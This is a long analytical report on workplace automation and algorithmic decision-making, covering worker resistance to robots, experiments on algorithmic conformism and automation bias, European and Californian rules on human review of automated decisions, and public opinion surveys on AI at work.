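*How does service robot anthropomorphism affect human co-workers?* (2023) also links resistance to fear for one's job. In its two experiments, a service robot's human-likeness affected employees' resistance and morale by changing how threatened they felt their job security was. If a clerk takes back the robot's work because she fears for her job, improving the robot won't help and may make her more afraid. A credible promise that she will keep her job might do more.

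Employees can also have good practical reasons to resist. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio that named its new robot to make it more acceptable as a "teammate", but the machine operators did not embrace it. Some worried that it threatened the core of their job. Others did not find it very useful, because it often stopped and they could load and unload parts faster themselves. The operators who found it slow were judging its performance rather than reacting out of fear of technology.

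Companies that want to return to manual work may no longer know how to do it. The firms in Modliński's study had not expected automated tasks to come back to people, so they had not kept process maps, which set out the steps of a task, or the documents needed to reconstruct them. The employees who once did the work had often left. Modliński recommends that companies keep these maps, plan for the robot's failure and prepare staff before introducing it.

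That advice is sensible, but a map may not be enough. Suppose an insurer's map shows a clerk checking each claim against the policy. It may omit that she used to phone the customer when a date looked wrong, because she never thought of this as a separate step. The insurer could preserve more of her knowledge by having staff process a few claims by hand each month, which would also show whether the map was still accurate.

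Six interviews can show that re-manualization happens, but they are too few to show how often it happens or which of the four causes is most common. Many of the experts the researchers approached refused to take part because they saw withdrawing a robot as a failure and worried about their organization's image. The most embarrassing cases are therefore probably missing, and they may have had other causes.

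### Bonuses and a say in the technology

Workers generally do not expect to lose out from new technology. In January 2024, Armstrong and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries about the effects of automation and new technologies on their jobs. In every country, more workers expected to gain control over what they do and when they do it than to lose it. The difference was 14 percentage points in the United States and 40 in Italy. The United States was the only country where more workers expected their job security to suffer than to improve, by 5 points.

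These answers cover technologies from robot arms to AI tools, many of which make no decisions. A worker might expect a robot that lifts boxes to give her more freedom to organise her day, but expect software that writes her schedule to give her less. Amazon, which has a stake in the results, sponsored the survey, although the researchers designed it and analysed the results independently.

Workers who felt that their employer valued them and those who were satisfied with their jobs were more positive about automation. This supports the idea that people's reactions to a machine depend partly on what they expect their employer to do with it. But cheerful people may rate both their boss and the machine highly, so the link does not prove that treating workers better would make them more positive about automation.

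An experiment within the survey gives better evidence about two things an employer might offer, a say in how a technology is used and a bonus for using it productively. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups and told them all that their employer would give them a fictitious technology called Alpha. One group learned nothing more, another learned that they could give input on how best to use Alpha, and the third learned that they would receive a bonus if it made them more productive. Participants then rated how Alpha would affect aspects of their work such as pay, skills, control and job security.

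The average rating among those who received neither offer was 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how each offer changed this average, with approximate intervals calculated from the rounded results.

| Offer | Change in average rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input on how to use Alpha | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Bonus for higher productivity | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

The bonus had a statistically significant but tiny effect. It raised the average rating by 0.05 points, as much as if one worker in twenty had raised her rating by a full point and nobody else had changed theirs. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because pay was one of the five things participants rated, and a quarter-point rise in that rating alone would have produced the whole effect. But workers who read about the bonus also expected Alpha to be better for their job security. Armstrong and colleagues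 suggest that these workers may have taken the bonus as a sign of a healthy company that invests in its staff.

The result for input is more surprising because earlier research found that technology works better when employees help decide how their firm uses it. Each group had about 3,000 people, so the experiment probably did not miss a substantial benefit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have taken the chance to give input seriously because they only read about it, and that many workers may care more about other things. In the United States, 70 per cent rated pay as important to enjoying their work, 60 per cent safety and comfort, and 57 per cent control over what they do and when.

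Those percentages are too close to explain why the offer had no effect, so it seems more likely that the offer was weak. Being asked for input gives workers no authority, because an employer can ignore every suggestion, and experienced workers have probably seen this happen. In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, by contrast, participants could change the algorithm's forecasts themselves, and even a small amount of control made them more willing to use the algorithm.

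Workers can also have a collective say that an employer can't easily ignore. Armstrong and colleagues cite the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which negotiated over how studios could use generative AI for work its members had done. Their experiment did not test such an arrangement. A fairer test of worker input would give some employees a real vote on, for example, which complaints the software may settle alone, and compare them with employees who could only make suggestions.

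The experiment also does not show that employers should pay people to accept machines. Participants rated Alpha's likely effects on their jobs but were not asked whether it should make decisions. And a productivity bonus could make employees less careful. A clerk who earns more by closing more complaints has a reason to approve the answers that software proposes without reading them.

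## Does human sign-off keep the decision in human hands?

A person who must sign off on a machine's recommendation can reject it, but may just approve whatever it recommends. In an experiment on workplace discipline, people who saw harsh recommendations from software chose harsher penalties than people who decided unaided, even though they could reject every recommendation. Laws in Europe and California still rely on a human decision-maker to protect people from automated decisions. These laws protect people least when the reviewer has no information beyond what the software had.

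### Five disciplinary cases

Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022), in *Fired by an algorithm?*, tested whether people would oppose software that recommended excessive punishments. Six human resources (HR) professionals first chose penalties for fictional employees who had broken a rule at work. The researchers kept the five cases on which the experts agreed most. The possible penalties were no consequence (0), verbal counselling (1), a written warning (2), suspension with an improvement plan (3), and dismissal (4).

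The participants were final-year HR management students who had done a six-month apprenticeship and thought they were trying out new software. One group judged the cases unaided. The other group saw a recommendation for each case, supposedly from an algorithm trained on over 1,000 real disciplinary cases, and either accepted it or chose another penalty. The researchers had actually set the recommendations themselves, without an algorithm.

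The experiment needs the unaided group because a student who dismisses a thief on the software's advice might have dismissed her without it. Since the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, the difference between the groups' decisions estimates the effect of the recommendations.

| Case | Experts | Software | Average without software | Average with software | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
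| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.046 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 | 0.046 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 | 0.117 |
| Racial discrimination, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 | 0.163 |
| Sexual harassment, alleged and under investigation | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 0.533 |

The last column gives the effect size η² (eta squared), which is roughly the share of the variation in penalties that is associated with having seen a recommendation. It is about 5 per cent in the two cases of lateness and 53 per cent in the harassment case. All five differences were statistically significant.

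The students followed the software less closely in one of the five cases. When it recommended suspending a woman for being late twice, their average moved only 28 per cent of the way from the unaided average to the recommendation, compared with 70 to 86 per cent in the other four cases. The suspension was the only recommendation two steps harsher than the experts' choice, so the students may have resisted it because it was plainly excessive, though one case is not enough to establish that.

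Bartosiak and Modliński call this behaviour *algorithmic conformism*: adopting an algorithm's recommendation that one would not have reached alone. Modliński classes it as informational conformism, in which people follow others because they treat those others' judgment as information. He warns that a system meant only to recommend can become semi-autonomous if a company employs nobody who resists it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the staff would keep formal authority while the software gained real authority.

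### Did the software make the decisions worse?

The experiment is better evidence that the software influenced the students than that it misled them. In his later summary, Modliński writes that the unaided students chose the same penalties as the managers. That is true of the second lateness case and the discrimination case, where the averages are nearly the same. But in the harassment case, the experts chose suspension, while most unaided students must have chosen no penalty, since their average was 0.33. The students who saw the software's advice averaged 3.03, almost exactly the experts' choice.

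The software therefore drew students away from the experts in three cases and towards them in two. In one of those two, the theft, the software's recommendation was no harsher than the experts'. A student with six months' experience also had some reason to defer to advice she believed was based on 1,000 real cases. Whether she should have deferred in the harassment case depends on whether one thinks the experts were right to suspend a man before the investigation finished.

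The published figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, 45 students saw the recommendations and 31 did not. But 45 people choosing whole numbers cannot produce the average of 3.90 in the theft case, because a total of 175 points gives 3.89 and 176 gives 3.91, whereas 31 people with a total of 121 points can. The other averages and the statistical tests also fit only if the harsher group had 31 members.

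The paper most likely swapped the two group sizes, though confirming this would require the original data. If it swapped the penalties instead, the recommendations made students more lenient in all five cases, which is less plausible but would reverse the main result. The mix-up also affects the finding that students with the software decided faster. The group of 45 took 104 seconds on average and the group of 31 took 133, so if the group of 31 had the software, students with it were slower.

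The analysis excluded 30 of the 106 students who took part, including everyone who spent under 40 seconds on the five cases. The researchers reasonably assumed that these students had not read the cases. But an employee who accepts five recommendations without reading the files is the most worrying kind of conformist, so the exclusions may have made the software look less influential than it would be in a real office.

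The study also had no group that received the same harsh advice from a person. Students might have followed an experienced HR manager just as closely, or more so. Agreeing with the software also took less effort than rejecting it, because a student who rejected a recommendation still had to pick a penalty. Some of the effect may come from that convenience and have little to do with algorithms.

Bartosiak and Modlinski note that their results contrast somewhat with those of Bigman and Gray, whose participants disliked machines making moral decisions. The two findings are compatible. A student may think that a computer should not fire anyone and still let its recommendation determine her own choice, because she feels she is the one deciding. If so, objecting to machines making decisions will not keep people from being swayed by their advice.

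### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Sign-off mostly guards against the first mistake. If a fraud detector wrongly clears an invoice and only flagged invoices go to a clerk, she cannot catch the error.

Automation bias means relying too much on a machine, while algorithmic conformism means changing one's mind to follow a machine's advice. Someone who conforms to sound advice may be right to do so. To measure automation bias, an employer therefore has to know which of the software's recommendations were wrong, not just how often reviewers agreed with it.

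In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people review an AI's suggestions more carefully. Some people had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses software by asking staff what they like could end up with the least effective safeguard.

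Explanations meant to help reviewers catch an AI's errors can have the opposite effect. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent reason for dismissing an employee can persuade a reviewer even if it is false, so it helps only if the reviewer can check it, for example by opening the attendance record it cites.

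Holding people accountable has worked better. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests employers should choose carefully what they hold reviewers accountable for. A manager who praises staff for closing many files gives them a reason to agree with the software, since agreeing is quicker.

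Even a reviewer who catches many errors may not improve the decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50, but she also overturns 30 of the 950 that were right. The final decisions still contain 50 mistakes:

| | Wrong without review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| The software's 50 wrong recommendations | 50 | 20 |
| The software's 950 right recommendations | 0 | 30 |
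| All 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

She has caught 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturned only about 3 per cent of the sound recommendations, yet the total is unchanged because there are far more sound ones. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. This helps to explain why people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). The paper, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled more than a hundred experiments.

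Most of these experiments measured accuracy on tasks with a known answer. Disciplinary decisions often have no known answer, because people can agree on what an employee did and still disagree about the right penalty. In such cases, a reviewer may help in ways other than improving accuracy, such as by hearing the employee's side.

### When is a score already a decision?

The best-known law on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually qualify.

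The article allows such decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when European or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank could have an employee sign each refusal and then claim that a human had decided. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the students in Bartosiak and Modlinski's experiment had complete authority to reject the software's advice, and most of them had relevant training. They would probably have met the standard while still largely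 following its advice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. It said that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decisions.

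The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, borrowers would have nobody to turn to, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have denied making any decision.

This ruling brings the law closer to recognizing real authority, because the Court considered how much the score influenced the outcome and did not treat the bank employee's formal right to lend anyway as decisive. The ruling could also affect suppliers of other scores, such as a company that rates job applicants for employers who rarely interview anyone with a low rating.

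The Court did not specify how much influence amounts to drawing strongly on a score, and counting how often a lender follows the score would not settle this. But a blind comparison like the one at the refund desk could help show how many refusals the score caused.

In a later case, in February 2025, the Court held that people affected by automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used, and that handing over a formula is not enough. Such an explanation helps a rejected borrower more than the reviewer, because the borrower knows her own circumstances and can recognise a false assumption about them.

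Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine in many more situations, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene on request. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

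For many decisions, the British reform in effect moves the human check from before the decision to after it, which lets an organisation go from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level scale. Whether this weakens protection depends on who complains. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 50 applicants. If staff must approve every refusal beforehand and they catch one error in five, they help 10 applicants. Now suppose the machine decides alone and 20 of the 50 ask for a review. If the reviewer corrects half of those refusals, she also helps 10.

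Prior approval doesn't protect people whose files make a wrong decision look convincing. Review on request lets the reviewer handle fewer cases and hear from the person concerned, but it misses people who don't know they can complain or are too tired or busy to do so. The correction may also come too late for someone who has already lost the flat she wanted to buy.

### Designing for oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their decisions. Under *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system.

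Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, and requires the system's design to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness is a weak remedy, though. A careless developer might think an on-screen warning that the system can be wrong is enough, but a reviewer who knows this in general can still believe the recommendation in front of her. The experiments on deciding first suggest that delaying the recommendation or giving her a blank form would help more.

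The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed its oversight rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, dismissal and credit scoring. For AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an employee in most of the EU who objects to automated management has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

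The EU's Platform Work Directive gives more specific protection to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes it as banning dismissal by algorithm. Platforms must also explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can contest significant decisions and have a human review them.

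Unlike most other laws, the directive also covers the working conditions of reviewers. People who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A reviewer who reinstates a courier may have to justify her decision to a manager who trusts the software, while nobody asks her to justify agreeing with it. Protection from dismissal limits the consequences of disagreeing, but it does not remove this imbalance.

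Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

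The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, so the delay affects many of them. The Commission can take a state to court over the delay, and the court can impose fines. In 2025, for example, Germany had to pay 34 million euros for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked.

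Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who does not find delays in implementing the platform work directive especially worrying in countries with recent or coming elections. She is more concerned that some governments will use the directive to reduce existing protections, and sees a serious risk of this in the Czech Republic.

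### California's rule on dismissals

California specifies what a human reviewer must do in more detail than most jurisdictions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the law, as quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition covers any system that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people.

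If the employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. She may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If she cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. On request, it must describe the data about her that the system used. Once someone shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision is valuable because an employee could hardly prove from outside how closely a manager had read her file.

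National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of the rule working well. Software that analyses timecards flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer reads her file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer can no longer use the flag against her. The reviewer succeeds because the file records the reason for her absence, which the timecards do not show.

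But the law does not require her to look at the file. She may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, and the timecards would confirm that the employee was absent. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to do an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. This requirement would have made it harder to turn the review into a formality, but the final text dropped it.

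Corroboration may also miss the kind of bias that Bartosiak and Modlinski built into their invented system, which had the facts right but recommended too severe a penalty. A reviewer who checks whether the senior executive was late twice will find that she was, and may conclude that the record supports suspending her. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask what penalty they would have chosen themselves, preferably before seeing the system's answer, and the law does not require them to do that.

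Another weakness is that the law does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could claim that its managers treat the score as one factor among several, and would then owe the employee neither corroboration nor a notice. The experiment shows why managers may sincerely believe this and be wrong. The students with the software could have cited the employee's conduct, age and years of service as their reasons, even though their penalties differed from those of students who saw the same details without a recommendation.

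The final law is also narrower than its predecessors. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill with the same name. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom agreed unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill would require notices from firms using even "the most innocuous tools". He also thought its ban on basing decisions primarily on customer ratings could prevent employers from rewarding good staff. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors.

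The 2026 bill lost further provisions in the legislature. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions covered "deactivation", the blocking of a worker's account on an app, and let workers sue for damages themselves. Now only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a civil penalty of 500 dollars per violation and possibly other remedies in court. The bill doesn't help a contract driver who loses access to his app, whereas the European directive was written largely for people like him.

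### Should the law require sign-off?

Supporters of mandatory sign-off want someone to be answerable for each decision. Requiring a named person to approve every dismissal removes some of the doubt about accountability that managers reported in the OECD's survey. It also gives the employee someone to argue with. She can explain, for example, that she was caring for a sick parent, which no timecard would show.

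*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents California's law as a way to prevent abuses by requiring human oversight and verification. But the law scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are generally unable to perform the oversight such policies require. The requirement can then do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use.

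Green argues that sign-off can also shift responsibility to the wrong person. When an algorithm recommends a bad decision and a caseworker approves it, the agency can blame her for not catching the error, even though it chose the algorithm and gave her forty files to read that morning. The employee with the least control over the system would then be the one held accountable. The die-rolling experiments suggested that people can feel less responsible for what a machine does when they delegate to it, and having a formal reviewer would let senior managers feel the same way.

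Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could examine this justification before the agency went ahead. Green wrote about governments, but a works council or a regulator could ask an employer for the same evidence.

One reply is that a weak check is still better than none. If a reviewer catches one wrongful dismissal in five, the employees whose jobs she saves are better off. Green's proposal does not help employees whose firms have already installed the software. This reply works only if the reviewer doesn't replace a stronger safeguard or introduce as many errors as she removes. It also fails if the firm would not have used the software without her, which is Green's main concern.

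Sign-off may also be useful because it is slow. Bartosiak and Modlinski mention Xsolla, a company that dismissed 150 employees on the advice of a system that evaluated their performance. If a manager had to spend 20 minutes on each file, reviewing 150 dismissals would take 50 hours. Even a manager who agreed with the system every time would have to look at each record first, and some employers would reconsider before starting. But this benefit disappears if the manager can approve all 150 with one click, and California's law does not prescribe a minimum effort.

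Bartosiak and Modlinski propose that companies look for "algorithmic nonconformists" as reviewers, people who tend to oppose a system's suggestions when these raise ethical doubts, and find out whether employees can learn this attitude. Their experiment did not identify such people. The students' histories of reprimands at school or work, for instance, made no significant difference to the penalties they chose. A reviewer who often disagrees may also disagree in the wrong cases, as in the example with 30 corrections and 30 new mistakes.

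Green's demand for evidence seems more promising, and a firm could meet part of it cheaply. It could slip some deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewer's work, without letting any take effect, and count how many she rejects. If she rejected 14 out of 20, her true rejection rate would probably be between 46 and 88 per cent. With 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 60 to 79 per cent. The wrong recommendations should include some that get the facts right but are too harsh, and the firm should also count how many sound recommendations she overturns.

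None of the laws described here requires such a test. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably ask a developer or an employer to prove that it is. California's notice to a dismissed employee must state that a person corroborated the system's output. The notice would be more useful to her if it also had to state how often that person had disagreed with the system.

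## Does the wider public accept machine decisions, and does experience change its view?

Laws that restrict automated decisions seem to have public support, at least in Europe. In a 2024 survey across the European Union, 74 per cent of people said it was important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work. Other large surveys suggest that most people accept a machine's help with a decision but want a person to keep much of the control.

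Growing use of AI has not made the public as a whole more favourable to it. Many more American adults used AI chatbots in 2026 than in 2024, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. People who use AI a lot tend to trust it more, though some of them probably trusted it before they started.

### Shifts, hiring and dismissal

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports on an April and May 2024 Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people in all 27 EU member states. Interviewers asked them how positively or negatively they viewed the use of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" for eight purposes at work.

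| Use at work | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocating tasks or managing shifts | 49% | 44% |
| Collecting and processing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% |
| Gathering extra information on job applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selecting job applicants | 36% | 57% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% |
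| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% |

Opposition to automatic firing was widespread and strong, with 54 per cent viewing it very negatively. But only this item included the word "automatically", so people may have objected because losing a job is so serious, because no manager was involved, or both. To separate these reasons, the survey would also have needed to ask about a manager firing someone on software's advice, and about software changing shifts without asking a manager.

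The other items don't specify whether a person approves the result. The interviewers also defined digital technologies broadly enough to include laptops and project management software, so someone who approved of using them to allocate tasks may have been thinking of a shared calendar.

A favourable view of AI at work is a poor predictor of what people will let it decide. In Denmark, 86 per cent viewed robots and AI at work positively, compared with 62 per cent across the EU, but only 2 per cent of Danes viewed automatic firing positively, the lowest share in the EU. Poland had the highest share, at 33 per cent, though more than six in ten people there viewed automatic firing negatively. Several of Modliński's studies used Polish participants, so people elsewhere in Europe may be less willing to let a machine decide than his results suggest.

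### Two majorities in one survey

The same people can seem to favour or oppose machine decisions, depending on how a question is worded. In the Eurobarometer survey, 53 per cent agreed that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace, but 74 per cent thought it important to prohibit "fully automated decision-making processes".

The first question is about whether machines can decide well, and the second is about whether they should decide with nobody involved. Choudhuri and colleagues also drew this distinction. People can agree with both without contradicting themselves, and at least 27 per cent must have done so, because the two shares add up to 127 per cent.

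The European Commission (2025) reported that a majority supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work. Answers to the question about accuracy do not show this, because someone who thinks software could pick the best applicant may still want a manager to choose.

The 74 per cent figure needs caution too. The rule was one of five that interviewers presented as ways of "addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of technology, and between 72 and 82 per cent of people called each of them important. A protective rule is easy to support when nobody mentions its drawbacks. If interviewers had said that applicants would wait longer for an answer, the majority might have been smaller.

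### How much should the machine decide?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked employees to divide managerial decisions between people and AI. The decisions included hiring, promotion, pay rises and allocating work. The question was part of a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

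| Most acceptable split | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Humans 100%, AI 0% | 14% |
| Humans 75%, AI 25% | 45% |
| Humans 50%, AI 50% | 29% |
| Humans 25%, AI 75% | 10% |
| Humans 0%, AI 100% | 2% |

Most employees wanted AI to have some part in these decisions, but 88 per cent wanted people to have at least half. It is hard to tell what arrangement they had in mind, because a split of 75 per cent human to 25 per cent AI could describe a firm whose software rejects a quarter of job applicants on its own, or one whose software advises a manager on every applicant. Only the first firm has delegated any decisions. Only the 2 per cent of employees who chose AI alone clearly accepted managerial decisions without human involvement.

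The study's headline figure for acceptance is much higher, at 72 per cent. It combines the 33 per cent who highly or completely accepted the use of AI with the 39 per cent who accepted it moderately. People can accept the use of AI without accepting that it should make decisions.

Among all respondents, 52 per cent were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42 per cent in human resources. Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to rely on a system's output or share information with it, so a patient could trust AI to read her scan but still want a doctor to choose her treatment. The researchers think the higher figure for healthcare partly reflects people's trust in medical professionals. If so, some of the 52 per cent may have expected a doctor to check the AI's output.

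### Benefits claims and personal control

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults for the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Seventy per cent said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefits claims, and 61 per cent said the same about identifying suspects in a crime. The share was lower, at 46 per cent, for mental health support, which people in Wheeler and colleagues' study of everyday tasks were also reluctant to hand over.

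The question about fraud does not distinguish software that flags a claim for a caseworker from software that stops the payment. No more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to have a big role in any area in the survey.

People were similarly cautious about their own lives. While 73 per cent would let AI assist with their daily activities at least a little, only 13 per cent would let it assist a lot. Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, and 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. These figures imply that at least 34 per cent wanted more control and would also accept some help.

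People who want more control may want different things. One may want to turn off the AI summaries in her search engine, while another may want to appeal when software rejects her loan application. A single question about control cannot show which kind of control people want, or whether they would insist on approving each decision.

### More use, but no less concern

If using AI reassured people, we might expect concern to fall as more people used it. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 participants and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

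| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question used slightly different wording. Nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Concern has barely changed since, and the two-point rise in the latest year could be due to chance.

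Use grew quickly over the same period. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49 per cent used AI chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024. The question had changed, so the exact increase is uncertain. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly.

While the average stayed stable, views in two age groups also moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Smaller groups have wider margins of error, but these changes are probably too large to be due to chance alone.

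Younger adults were also more likely to use ChatGPT in the February survey, at 57 per cent of those under 50 against 28 per cent of older adults. Yet in June 2026, 73 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. A young translator who finds a chatbot impressive may worry about her career for that very reason. The figures make it hard to argue that familiarity alone brings approval, but they do not show that using chatbots makes people worried.

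Chatbot use is also a limited test of delegation. People most often used chatbots to search for information, so many may be familiar with a chatbot's advice without ever having let it make a decision.

Comparisons of different people at a single time show a more positive link between experience and acceptance. In the Eurobarometer survey, 66 per cent of workers who were aware that their employer used digital technologies to manage staff thought AI could make accurate decisions, compared with 44 per cent of those who were not aware. Aware workers were also more positive about using such technologies to allocate tasks or manage shifts (63 against 36 per cent).

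Their experience may have reassured them, but there are other explanations. Some workplaces explain their technology to staff and use it well, which would give workers there reason to be both aware of it and positive about it. Workers who are interested in technology may also be more likely to notice it. And people can be aware of software that manages their colleagues without experiencing its decisions themselves.

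Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that people who used AI more often trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.48. Yet in the countries they surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, trust fell and worry rose, even though more employees were using AI at work. These results could both be true if people who trust AI start using it early, while others start later and with less enthusiasm because their colleagues or employer expect it. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI.

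In organisations that used AI, employees who trusted it more examined its output less critically, after the researchers accounted for other factors such as knowledge of AI. Experience that makes a clerk more willing to use software may therefore also lead the clerk to check its output less carefully.

### What driverless taxis could show

Riding in a driverless taxi is a more direct way to experience delegation than using a chatbot. The passenger chooses the destination, but the car decides when to brake, turn or give way, and she cannot approve each manoeuvre. But asking passengers whether they trust the car is a poor way to find out whether riding changed their minds.

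Passengers choose to ride in self-driving taxis, so they may have been less afraid of the technology from the start, or more curious about it. They may also differ from other people in religiosity and gender, both of which were linked to attitudes to self-driving cars in Modliński's survey. A survey of current customers also leaves out anyone who stopped riding after a frightening trip.

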